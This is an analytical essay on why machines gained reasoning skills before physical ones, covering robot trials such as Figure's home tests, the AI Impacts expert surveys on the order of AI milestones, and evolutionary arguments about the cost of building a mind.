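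Management is the least certain of the four. In 2025, Anthropic let a version of its Claude model run a small office shop for about a month, controlling stock and prices. It sold some goods at a loss, gave away discounts and ended with less money than it started with, though this was only one shop and the model is now obsolete. Erdil expected a severe shortage of data on management, and thought AI would make managers more productive while people kept the jobs for social and legal reasons. This kind of forecast is hard to check, because a company in which AI does much of the thinking may look the same from outside.

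### What robots could do by late 2026

A video of a robot doing housework doesn't show how often the robot fails, because one success is compatible with a success rate of 95% or 5%. In January 2026 the American company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot emptying and refilling a dishwasher. Ngo (2026) reports in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* that the robot made 61 separate movements in four minutes without help.

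Figure published more informative results that September. It took a humanoid with a new model, Helix 2.5, into 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes strict rules. To tidy a room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, taking at most a minute for each. Partial success earned no credit, and a trial counted as a failure if anyone stepped in for safety. For each chore, Figure used the same fixed version of the model in every home.

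The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had trained it on all three chores elsewhere, as Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports. The results are the company's own, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have had no independent peer review. With 420 trials, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 52% to 61% for the true rate, and repeated trials in the same home would widen it.

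A robot that handles nearly every object correctly can still leave nearly half its chores unfinished, because a single mistake is enough to leave a chore incomplete. If a robot puts away each toy with probability p, and one toy doesn't affect the next, it clears n toys with probability pⁿ. For 14 toys, a 56% success rate corresponds to about 96% per toy. To clear the room 99% of the time, the robot could fail on only about one toy in 1,400. These numbers are only an illustration, since Figure's 56% is an average over three chores.

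Laboratory results vary widely, even for a single model. Many groups now test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *RxBrain* (2026), Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model succeeded in 82% of trials on three household tasks, with 100 trials per task. In *HEIR* (2026), the same model succeeded in 37% of trials on 20 pick-and-place tasks, with three trials per task, while the best model in that test reached 68%. Both groups first trained the models further on their own data. *HEIR* does not report scores for the unadapted models, which often failed so badly that a comparison would have meant little.

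Results also depend on scoring rules. The robots in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) completed 92.5% of short one-armed tasks of a familiar kind and scored 86.6% for cleaning a table. The table-cleaning score includes credit for each completed step, so it is not directly comparable to Figure's all-or-nothing 56%. At the low end, *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) reports 18% for ACT, an older method, in familiar conditions and 8% in unfamiliar ones. ACT folded a towel in two of five attempts in familiar conditions and in none of five in unfamiliar ones.

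Factories, by contrast, had about five million industrial robots at work in 2025, according to an International Federation of Robotics count cited by Market Business News. Most repeat a programmed movement at a station that engineers have arranged so that the robot needs to perceive very little. Physical work was therefore among the first kinds of work that machines took over, as long as people could remove the variation from it.

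Humanoids have begun to work in factories under similar conditions. Figure's previous robot loaded sheet metal for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina during 2025. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that it loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours and that its forearm failed most often. The company aimed to place over 99% of loads correctly and to need no human intervention during a shift, but it doesn't report whether the robot met either target. The totals average about one load of three parts every 150 seconds, against a required cycle of 84 seconds, though the hours may include waiting and tests. BMW Group, which put up extra barriers around the robot, concludes that humanoids can do precise, repeatable work safely in real production.

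Larger deployments of humanoid robots are still mostly plans. The logistics company GXO intends to put up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials go well, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot whose owners can book a remote human operator for tasks it can't do alone.

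The manual half of Erdil's forecast has held up. A robot that succeeds about half the time at making a bed in an unfamiliar home is a long way from repairing plumbing, which differs from house to house and where a mistake can cause a flood. Surgery may be the exception on his list. In July 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had clipped and cut the vessels of eight pig gallbladders without a surgeon guiding it. The work required considerable dexterity, although the organs were outside the body, so the robot didn't have to deal with bleeding or movement from breathing.

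### Narayanan's objections

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he complains that nobody has ever tested it. A proper test would take a fair sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for machines, and check whether the two ratings are negatively correlated. AI researchers talk mostly about tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, such as football, or the reverse, such as searching the web. They ignore thousands of tasks that are easy for both, like judging how bright an image is, and many that are hard for both, like predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script.

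A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let a be the number of tasks that are easy for both and d the number that are hard for both, with b and c for the two mixed kinds. The usual correlation for such a table is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

If researchers leave out the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, a and d are zero and φ is −1, a perfect negative correlation, for any nonzero b and c. If all four groups are the same size, φ is 0.

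Narayanan is right about the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. But the formula also shows that no correlation of this kind means much until someone decides how to count tasks, and there is no natural way to do so, because one can always add another thousand trivial calculations. A better test would use a list drawn up for another purpose. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania came close to this when they rated about 19,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. Better-paid jobs generally had more tasks that a language model could speed up, while dishwashers and motorcycle mechanics had none. However, the researchers were rating a technology that produces text, so manual jobs were bound to score low, and nobody has done the same with measured performance across both software and robots. The objection therefore still mostly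 holds, though it is weaker against Erdil, who doesn't claim a negative correlation, only that the history of selection helps to explain which tasks are hard for machines.

Narayanan also denies that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which could work out how to stack blocks. They did well in closed domains, where someone can state all the rules, but failed elsewhere. Reasoning about the real world needs common sense, which people usually count among the things that are hard for machines. Narayanan suggests that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without everything animals learned before it. This seems right as a criticism of Moravec's own examples, because STRIPS was no closer to practising law than a chess program is.

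As a claim about AI in 2026, it is much less convincing. General-purpose models have learned a fair amount of common sense from text, and they reason in ordinary language about problems that nobody has translated into formal rules. They could do this before robots could reliably fold laundry, so Moravec's order holds even for a kind of reasoning he wasn't describing. Narayanan's examples of unsolved problems are replacing human expertise in law and in scientific research, which is a higher standard than the kitchen tasks robots still fail at. A fair comparison would hold both to the same standard, such as an ordinary adult's performance, and by that standard reasoning is well ahead.

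Narayanan's best historical case is computer vision. Recognising objects was a standard example of a problem that was easy for people and hard for machines until 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Most of the ideas behind it had existed since the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out, and graphics processors made them practical. Vision did arrive decades after checkers, as the paradox implies, but the paradox was a poor guide to timing. Someone who relied on it in 2010 would have expected a long wait, and AlexNet won two years later.

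Narayanan warns that the same thing could happen in robotics, and Figure's results make this more plausible. Figure first trained Helix 2.5 on a large collection of recorded human behaviour, then on examples of the three chores, and it succeeded in 56% of trials. A second model with the same design, trained on the same chore examples but without the recorded behaviour, succeeded in 9%. The skills were equally old in both cases. Their age may still make them harder to learn, but it didn't prevent a sixfold improvement from the additional training data.

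### Data and checking as rival explanations

Two other explanations for the order have nothing to do with ancestry. The first is the supply of data. People have written down an enormous amount of language, mathematics and code, but there is no comparable record of the forces in a hand as it folds a sheet. The second is how easily answers can be checked. A program can test a chess move or a formal proof, so a machine can make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Narayanan points out that nobody can do the same with millions of legal arguments, because there is no quick and accurate way to tell good ones from bad.

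Experiments support the first explanation directly. Besides Figure's comparison, Physical Intelligence trained versions of π0.5 in 2025 with parts of the data removed. The model trained on all the data followed its instructions 94% of the time in unfamiliar conditions. The rate fell to 33% without recordings from robots in many other places, and to 80% without images and text from the web. Recordings of people can help even without any robot data. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a network that learned to steer a humanoid through rooms using only video of people.

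Walking is a good test of the second explanation, because ease of checking and evolutionary age predict different results. Robots walk far better than they fold cloth, although animals have walked on land for well over 300 million years and people have folded cloth for some tens of thousands at most. If age decided the matter, walking should be harder for machines. In 2022 researchers at ETH Zurich reported that a four-legged robot had completed a mountain hike without falling. It had learned largely in simulation, where it could practise very quickly and a computer could detect falls at once. Simulations of cloth are much less realistic. Someone who favours the age explanation could answer that folding draws on hand control and vision, which are also very old. But then the age of a skill depends on how one describes it. Driving, for example, is about 140 years old as an activity, but as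 old as eyes if it is classed as a use of vision.

The table compares the explanations on seven skills. The entries are rough judgements, and "recent" follows Erdil in counting language as new.

| Skill | Evolutionary age | Recorded data | Quick automatic check | Machines by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | Recent | Plentiful | Yes | At or above expert level |
| Programming | Recent | Plentiful | Often, by running tests | Do much routine work |
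| Fluent writing | Recent | Plentiful | No | At or above ordinary level |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Very old | Plentiful since about 2010 | Yes, against labels | At or above ordinary level |
| Walking over rough ground | Very old | Scarce | Yes, in simulation | Good on many surfaces |
| Folding and tidying in a new home | Old hand and eye skills | Scarce until recently | Difficult | About half of trials in Figure's test |
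| Running a company | Recent | Scarce | No | Not shown |

Suppose the age explanation predicts early success for recent skills, the data explanation for skills with plentiful data, and the checking explanation for skills whose results can be checked quickly. Age is then right about four of the seven skills and wrong about photographs, walking and running a company. Data is wrong only about walking, and checking only about writing. A rule that a skill comes early if it has either plentiful data or quick checking is right about all seven. This is suggestive at most, because seven hand-picked cases are open to Narayanan's complaint about the paradox, and a rule with two alternative conditions will fit more cases than a rule with one.

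The age of a skill may also explain part of the data shortage. People use their oldest skills without noticing how. They can't describe how they keep their balance or recognise a friend's face, so they have never written it down, whereas they have to teach one another algebra in explicit steps. Evolution may therefore have made old skills hard to automate partly by keeping them out of the written record. That would explain why the paradox predicted progress fairly well while programs depended on explicit rules and text, and why it should become less useful as companies record behaviour directly.

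Figure's collection of recorded human activity now grows by about 35 minutes every second, according to 腾讯科技, in *Figure租了30套房*. That comes to around 50,000 hours a day, roughly as long as a ten-year-old has been awake since birth. A ten-year-old folds towels better than Figure's Helix 2.5, which seems to support Erdil's view that the brain has superior algorithms for physical tasks. But the brain also learns language from far less material than large language models do. A child might hear 100 million words by the early teens, while developers train the models on more than ten trillion words and pieces of words. If the brain's advantage is that large for a skill as new as language, a long history of selection can't be the only reason for it. Erdil could reply that the advantage may be even larger for movement. Nobody can yet tell, because no amount of data has so far produced a robot as dexterous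 as a person.

Household chores and the skilled trades could help test the competing explanations over the next few years. Both rely on the same evolutionarily old abilities of hand and eye, so if age alone mattered, machines should acquire them at about the same time. Companies can pay thousands of people to record themselves folding laundry, but recordings of plumbers tracing leaks behind walls are much harder to collect, and the pipes are harder still to simulate. If robots become dependable at laundry long before they can mend a leak, that would favour the explanation based on data and checking over the one based on age.

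## How well did experts forecast the order of machine skills?

The order in which machines gain skills, such as writing essays before folding shirts, is easier to explain afterwards than to predict, but AI researchers have put predictions on record. Since 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four surveys on when machines will be able to do particular tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. The researchers' ranking looks somewhat better than chance so far. Their largest mistakes were underrating machines at mathematics and overrating them at housework.

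### The four surveys

Grace, John Salvatier and three colleagues reported the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences in 2015. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the next two surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2022 they invited a random half of the authors at the same two conferences, and in 2023 they invited authors from six conferences and journals and offered $50 for taking part. The fourth survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

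| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 after exclusions | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The last two columns show the year by which respondents as a group thought there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task, or every job, better and more cheaply than people.

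The first two surveys covered the same 32 specific tasks, apart from small wording changes, and the 2023 survey added seven more. Nobody rated the whole list. In 2023 each person saw four tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Respondents estimated when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to.

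Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The other half gave the chance of success within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. From each person's three answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve Fᵢ(t), the probability that person i gives to the task being feasible within t years. They then averaged the curves of all N people:

F(t) = (1/N) Σ Fᵢ(t)

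The group's forecast is the year in which F(t) reaches one half. "Predicted year" below always means this even-odds year.

### Predictions and outcomes

The table covers nine tasks from the original list and three that first appeared in 2023. Each task's place in the 2023 order comes from a chart that seems to run from earliest to latest, since the years Grace and colleagues give in their text fit that order. The 33 earliest tasks were all predicted for 2033 or earlier.

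| Task | Predicted in 2016 | Place in 2023, out of 39 | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 5 | Done in effect, 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 | 24 | Not shown |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | 1 | Done, 2021 |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2026 | 2 | Done, 2022–23 |
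| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | 20 | Disputed |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 2034 | 32 | Not shown |
| Write fiction good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2049 | 26 | Not shown |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 30 | Done, 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 38 (2045) | Disputed |
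| Build a website that takes payments | Not asked | 14 (by 2028) | Done, about 2025 |
| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used software | Not asked | 33 | Done, 2025 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | Not asked | 36 (2040) | Not shown |

Some of the outcomes marked "done" rest on a judgement. Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, but it never entered the World Series. OpenAI's Codex could write simple programs from a description in 2021. The essay had to earn a high grade and pass plagiarism detectors, which ChatGPT and GPT-4 could probably manage from late 2022 or early 2023, because their essays are not copied from anywhere. (Software that looks for AI-written text is another matter.)

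The Putnam is an annual contest for North American undergraduates, and most entrants score a few points out of 120. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model specialised in mathematics had scored 118 on the 2024 problems, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. There is better independent evidence for the security task. In the final of a US government contest in August 2025, the teams' automated systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software and produced patches for 11 of them.

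Whether AI has met the song task is disputed because the AI-generated country hit of 2025 topped a much smaller chart than the Top 40. Research mathematics is even harder to settle because the task requires a system to work "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems as well as the proofs. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Journals have not had time to review them, and correct proofs wouldn't show who chose the problems or how interesting the results are.

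A task marked "not shown" may still be possible. Go is the clearest case. A top player may play 50,000 games in a lifetime, while AlphaGo played perhaps a hundred million against itself, and few laboratories have much reason to close that gap. StarCraft II, which is on the original list but not in the table, is a similar case. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, but it received information about the game through a special interface, and the survey's task requires a system to play from video of the screen. DeepMind then moved on to other work.

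### Scoring the order

A forecaster could be wrong by ten years on every task and still put the tasks in the right order, so the order has to be scored separately from the dates. Seven of the 2016 tasks have a fairly clear outcome. Machines have done four of them (poker, Python, the essay and the Putnam) and have not yet demonstrated the other three (laundry, Go and the novel).

These tasks can be compared two at a time. The predicted order of a pair is right if machines did the task with the earlier predicted year first. A task that machines have done counts as earlier than one they haven't, and two tasks can't be compared if machines haven't done either.

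- The four finished tasks make six pairs, all of them right.
- Laundry makes four pairs with the finished tasks. Only the one with poker is right, because respondents expected laundry before Python, the essay and the Putnam.
- Go also makes four pairs, and only the one with the Putnam is wrong.
- The novel has the same result as Go, although its predicted year was just one year before the Putnam's.

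With C right pairs and D wrong ones, a standard score runs from −1 for a fully reversed order to 1 for a perfect one:

(C − D) / (C + D) = (13 − 5) / (13 + 5) ≈ 0.44

Random guessing would score about 0. Every pair that respondents ordered wrongly includes laundry or the Putnam, and without laundry the score rises to 0.71. The score also depends on how disputed tasks are counted. It is 0.36 if research mathematics counts as done in 2026, because respondents expected it after laundry, Go and the novel, and 0.55 if it counts as not yet done. The 18 pairs come from only seven tasks, so one different outcome can change several pairs at once, and the second decimal place means little.

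The experts' dates were too late for some skills and too early for laundry. Machines reached the poker milestone about a year earlier than predicted, the Python and essay milestones about three years earlier, and the Putnam milestone 25 years earlier. The laundry milestone is already at least four years overdue. Moving all the forecasts earlier by the same amount would therefore improve some of them but make the laundry forecast worse.

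The 2023 survey can only be tested on tasks that machines could not yet do when people answered. Of those in the table, machines have since managed three (the payment website, the Putnam and the security flaw) but not the other four (laundry, the novel, Go and house wiring). Pairing each task done with each not done gives 12 pairs. Respondents ordered seven correctly and five incorrectly, for a score of 0.17. Coding agents can now also download and fine-tune a language model, another task on the 2023 list. Including it adds four correct pairs and raises the score to 0.38. The 2023 respondents had seen ChatGPT but did no better on this measure than those of 2016. However, their job was harder, because machines had already done the tasks that were easiest to place in order.

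### What respondents thought was hard

The 2016 predictions for laundry, a school essay, the Putnam and research mathematics run from 2022 to 2059, in roughly the order a person could learn them. Respondents seem to have judged difficulty for machines partly by difficulty for people, despite Moravec's paradox. They didn't judge every task this way. In 2023 they expected house wiring to take until 2040, later than almost everything else on the list, but before a good machine-learning paper (2042) or publishable theorems (2045).

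Their views on jobs follow a similar pattern. In 2023 some respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be fully automatable. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into standard categories, and the most common was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers. Science came next with 77, followed by healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment and media with 39. No category of manual trades was in the top five. Some respondents may have been thinking of their own job, perhaps because they had just answered a question about when machines could replace AI researchers.

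ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the forecast for a bestselling novel moved about six years earlier between the surveys, more than for any other task. The forecast for publishable theorems hardly moved, though its margin of error was about seven years in each direction. Respondents apparently took ChatGPT as evidence about writing but saw little in it about mathematics. This was reasonable at the time, because language models were poor at mathematics, but general models reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad less than two years later.

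Respondents also do not seem to have based their forecasts for general AI on their forecasts for single tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted year for the 32 tasks included in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, while the predicted year for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier.

In more recent forecasts about AI research, the hard part is choosing good ideas. Before an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of the paper's coauthors estimated the chance that an AI agent would produce a paper that the researchers who did the original work would rate highly enough to accept. Seven put it at 30% or less. Seven also expected any failure to come from a lack of creativity and judgement, and only one expected poor execution. The agents then did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the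 original researchers rejected both papers. Two papers are a very small sample, but the result fits the coauthors' expectation better than the older idea that tasks are harder for machines when people need more training to do them.

### Every task and every job

The largest gap in the surveys is between the forecast dates for two milestones that ought to arrive close together. Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern what is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it, and both exclude anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

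A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Yet the predicted year for all jobs was 69 years later than the one for all tasks in the 2023 survey, and 56 years later in the newest survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that respondents were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to account for the gap. Most of it seems to come from how the questions were asked.

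Nobody knows which part of the wording matters most. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all jobs, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. In the preprint of the article, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that "occupations" may make people think of physical work, or of when employers would actually replace staff, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

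Even specialists make that last mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's definition explicitly excludes deployment.

Smaller changes in wording matter too. In 2023, respondents asked to give a year for a fixed probability forecast machines that can do every task in 17 years, while those asked to give a probability for a fixed year forecast them in 34. The surveys average the two, and there is no evidence that either way of asking is more accurate. Rewriting a definition can also make results from different years hard to compare. For that reason, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of the data from a 2019 follow-up by other researchers as not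 directly comparable.

This should affect rankings of tasks less than dates, because all the tasks came in the same format. Comparing tasks with jobs is much riskier. In 2023, the predicted years for automating surgeons and AI researchers were later than the predicted year for machines that can do every task. Taken literally, these forecasts imply that machines will outperform people at every task a surgeon does before they can do a surgeon's job.

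### Signs that experts are too slow

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and members of the public, which track expert opinion more closely than occasional surveys can. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Institute concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

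In an earlier tournament, in 2022, the Institute asked participants how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists put the chance at 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, put it at 2.3%. AI did reach gold by then. One event doesn't prove a low probability wrong, but this was another large underestimate in mathematics, by different forecasters using a different method.

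The evidence so far suggests that experts' errors varied between skills, which makes their ranking less reliable. Their forecasts were much too late for mathematics and too early for laundry. Benchmarks probably can't correct this, because most of them test work done on a computer. Experts can learn from them that AI is progressing faster than expected, but they will learn little about robots.

### How much weight the surveys can bear

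Between 79% and 90% of the people invited didn't answer, which matters only if they would have answered differently. To look for signs of that, Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who had and hadn't responded in 2023. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among those who had. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts believes researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the newest survey too, because those companies publish less than they used to. These researchers may know more than others about what the next models can do, but they also have more reason to be optimistic about them.

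Vague tasks are a bigger problem for judging the order. No referee decides whether a novel is good enough for a bestseller list, which also depends on marketing, or whether a telephone banking system annoys customers more than a person would. The people best placed to say that a task has been done often work for the company whose system did it. Few of the forecasts have resolved cleanly, and Sarma and colleagues call the shortage of resolved forecasts a weakness of the whole field.

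The list of tasks also reflects what AI researchers were working on in 2016. Eight of the original 32 tasks involve games, and only three need a robot's body: folding laundry, assembling Lego and running a five-kilometre race. The 2023 survey added a fourth, wiring a house. The surveys therefore contain a good deal of evidence about the order in which machines learn different kinds of desk work, but very little about when they learn physical skills.

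## Does evolution show how long it takes to build a mind?

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced minds. It has no foresight, yet it led to human brains, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to build something comparable. This argument is a fairly strong reason to think that human-level AI is possible. It is much weaker evidence about when AI will reach that level, and no evidence about whether designed AI or copied brains will come first.

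### The argument and the comparison with flight

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the argument in two premises and a conclusion, roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution could do that, people can build human-level AI before long.
3. So human-level AI will exist before long, unless something stops people from building it.

Chalmers, a philosopher, uses "before long" to mean within centuries. He thought it more likely than not that human-level AI would exist by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Things that might stop people from building it include a nuclear war, a ban and a lack of interest.

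A critic could object that evolution needed supernatural help, extraordinary luck or a history too complicated to repeat. Chalmers therefore suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Someone who believes in miracles or extreme luck then has to reject the claim that evolution produced intelligence this way, rather than only the step from evolution to engineering.

Moravec drew a bolder conclusion in 1976, in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people achieved it. He thought the several kinds of animal intelligence should likewise give engineers "great confidence" of matching it "in short order".

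Birds showed that flight was possible, but not when people would build an aeroplane. They were just as visible around 1500, when Leonardo da Vinci was sketching flapping machines, as they were in 1900. Flight is also a favourable example because people eventually achieved it. By contrast, a bacterium can build a complete copy of itself from simple chemicals in under an hour, and no one has yet built a machine that reproduces from raw materials, though the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s how one could do so in principle.

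### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom point out that people who appeal to evolution may have either of two arguments in mind. The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution's success as evidence that the problem is not too hard:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing it was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
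4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will build human-level AI before too long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms has a particular method in mind. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that makes varied copies of candidate solutions, tests them, keeps the best and repeats the process. This version shares the first two premises above and continues differently:

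3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as led to human intelligence.
4. So people will be able to produce human-level AI by running evolutionary algorithms.

Both versions assume that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. That assumption has its own problem, because any species able to ask the question will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, however unlikely that was.

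The argument from problem difficulty also requires some reason to trust engineers' abilities, which evolution can't provide. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone with enough confidence in AI researchers doesn't need the argument, since very clever researchers could presumably solve problems that were extremely hard for evolution. The argument is therefore most useful to someone who has moderate confidence in engineers and wants to know whether the problem is easy enough that engineers might solve it.

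Neither version implies that engineers will follow evolution's path. The evolution of intelligence shows that selection can produce it, but not that selection is the only way or the easiest. For the same reason, neither version implies that machines will acquire abilities in the order animals did. Chalmers also leaves the route open. He lists brain emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and writing the program directly, and doubts only the last. People who expect ems first and people who expect designed AI first can both accept every premise.

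### What it would cost to rerun evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on how much computing it would take to reproduce evolution's work, which Shulman and Bostrom roughly estimate. They leave out most of life's history. The world has more than 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells, but engineers don't need to simulate their evolution, because computers run on electricity and don't depend on the chemistry of living cells. If the important discoveries lie in nervous systems, only the last billion years or less matter. Most of the computing would then go into simulating brains to see which ones work well.

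The estimate starts with the number of neurons alive at any time. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and giving each one the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly makes 10²⁴ neurons. This is generous, because many small insects have only a few thousand. Multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10²⁵. People hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ of them, with under 10¹¹ neurons each, or less than 10¹⁸ altogether.

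They then suppose that the simulation squeezes a billion years into one, so it must run 10⁹ times faster than life. If N is the number of neurons, s the speed-up and c the number of FLOP needed to simulate one neuron for one second of its life, the computer must run at a rate of

R = N × s × c = 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × c = 10³⁴ × c FLOP/s

c depends on how much detail the simulation includes. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, needs 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments need 1,000 to 10,000 times more than Hodgkin–Huxley. Models that treat groups of neurons together might need 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple model.

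| Level of detail | FLOP per neuron per simulated second | Rate needed (FLOP/s) | Total over the year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neurons with many compartments | About 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

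Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too small. At one FLOP per neuron, 10³¹ FLOP/s would be enough for only 10²² neurons, not 10²⁵.

The last column gives the total computation, which is the figure to compare with AI because researchers also describe the computation used to train a model as a total. The required rate depends on the arbitrary choice to finish in a year. A computer that took ten years could run at a tenth of the speed, but the total would be the same. That total is the one-year rate multiplied by the roughly 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year.

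When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the world's fastest supercomputer managed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. A century at that pace would multiply the supercomputer's speed by 10¹⁵, to 10³¹ FLOP/s. That roughly matches the lower end of their printed range but is only a thousandth of the corrected lower end. Their conclusion that even a century of such progress would not be enough is therefore better supported than the printed range suggests.

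Engineers presumably wouldn't need to repeat evolution step by step. Natural selection doesn't consistently favor intelligence, and often selects against it, because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Much selection goes into contests between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations appear again and again. A programmer could avoid much of this waste by selecting directly for reasoning, using a series of gradually harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom think such savings might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, but they can't say which.

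The estimate also leaves out the bodies and surroundings in which the brains would develop, and simulating a physically realistic world would take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than an imitation of nature. Testing the brains in real robots would avoid the need to simulate a world, but robots move in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

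### The genome information bottleneck

Erdil argues that evolution can't have been one enormous training run that ended with the human brain, because the genome is too small to store what a trained brain holds. An adult brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. If storing the strength of each one takes a byte, the brain holds around 100 terabytes. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each of which is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes (Erdil says 400). That is more than 100,000 times too small to store the connection strengths, even if the genome stored nothing else. The differences between one person's genome and another's fit into about 4 megabytes.

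Evolution must therefore have selected something more compact, such as the brain's general layout, its learning rules and some basic instincts. Each animal then had to acquire most of its connection strengths during its life. In AI terms, natural selection was roughly like choosing a network design and a training method, and childhood was like the training run.

This argument still allows the brain to have innate structure and abilities. A short set of rules can generate a very large structure, and a newborn foal can stand within hours. A few hundred megabytes is also enough for a design much more elaborate than today's language models, since a program that defines and trains one of those models can fit in well under one megabyte. The genome is too small to list what an adult knows, but it could make certain things easy to learn.

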